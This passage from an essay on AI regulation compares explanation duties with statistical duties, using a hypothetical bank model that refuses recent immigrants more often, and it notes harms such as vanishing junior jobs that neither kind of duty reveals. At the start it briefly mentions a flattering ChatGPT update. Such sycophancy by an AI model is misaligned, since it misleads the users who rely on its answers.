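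Neither law is designed to reveal harm that builds up without an incident. The flattering update to ChatGPT would probably not have counted as an incident, since no single conversation was a catastrophe. A benefit office with a three-year queue and a market where cover letters are no longer informative would not count either. In such cases, the model may be working exactly as its developer's framework specifies.

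### Does a refused borrower need reasons or statistics?

The duties reflect a disagreement about who an explanation is for. The Court of Justice reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. The Austrian social ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) similarly says that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. On this view, if a bank refuses a woman a loan and she loses a flat as a result, it doesn't help to tell her that the bank approves 80% of applicants like her.

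The case for statistics is that true and helpful reasons can conceal a harm. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications from recent immigrants and 1,000 from other people, and uses a model to refuse anyone who has lived at their address for less than two years. It refuses 400 of the immigrants and 100 of the others. Each of the 500 gets a letter clearly explaining that the bank would have accepted them if they had lived there longer. The letters may well satisfy the Court of Justice, but none of them shows that the bank refuses recent immigrants four times as often as other applicants.

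The bank's totals would show this at once, but not whether the rule is justified, because the bank doesn't know how many of the people it refused would have repaid. To find out, it would have to lend to some of them.

Suppose the bank refused five of the immigrants because their files contained somebody else's debts. Correcting this would lower the refusal rate among immigrants by at most half a percentage point, which no supervisor would notice. Each of the five could spot the mistake immediately if they knew which debts had counted against them. An impact assessment might include a warning that files can get mixed up, but these five people wouldn't learn from it that theirs had been.

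Statistics can help someone who has been refused a loan. An immigrant who suspects discrimination, for example, needs to know how the bank treats other people. A consumer group could also combine the reasons given to individuals by collecting a few hundred letters and counting how often the two-year rule comes up. But it would hear only from people who had asked for an explanation, and it couldn't calculate a refusal rate without figures on accepted applicants.

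Some harms would fall outside both kinds of duty. If employers stop advertising junior jobs because they expect AI to do the work, graduates receive no rejection that they could ask an employer to explain. Each employer could also assess its own AI system honestly without noticing that openings were disappearing across the occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues needed a payroll company's records to see that pattern in America, and none of the laws in the table requires anyone to supply such records.
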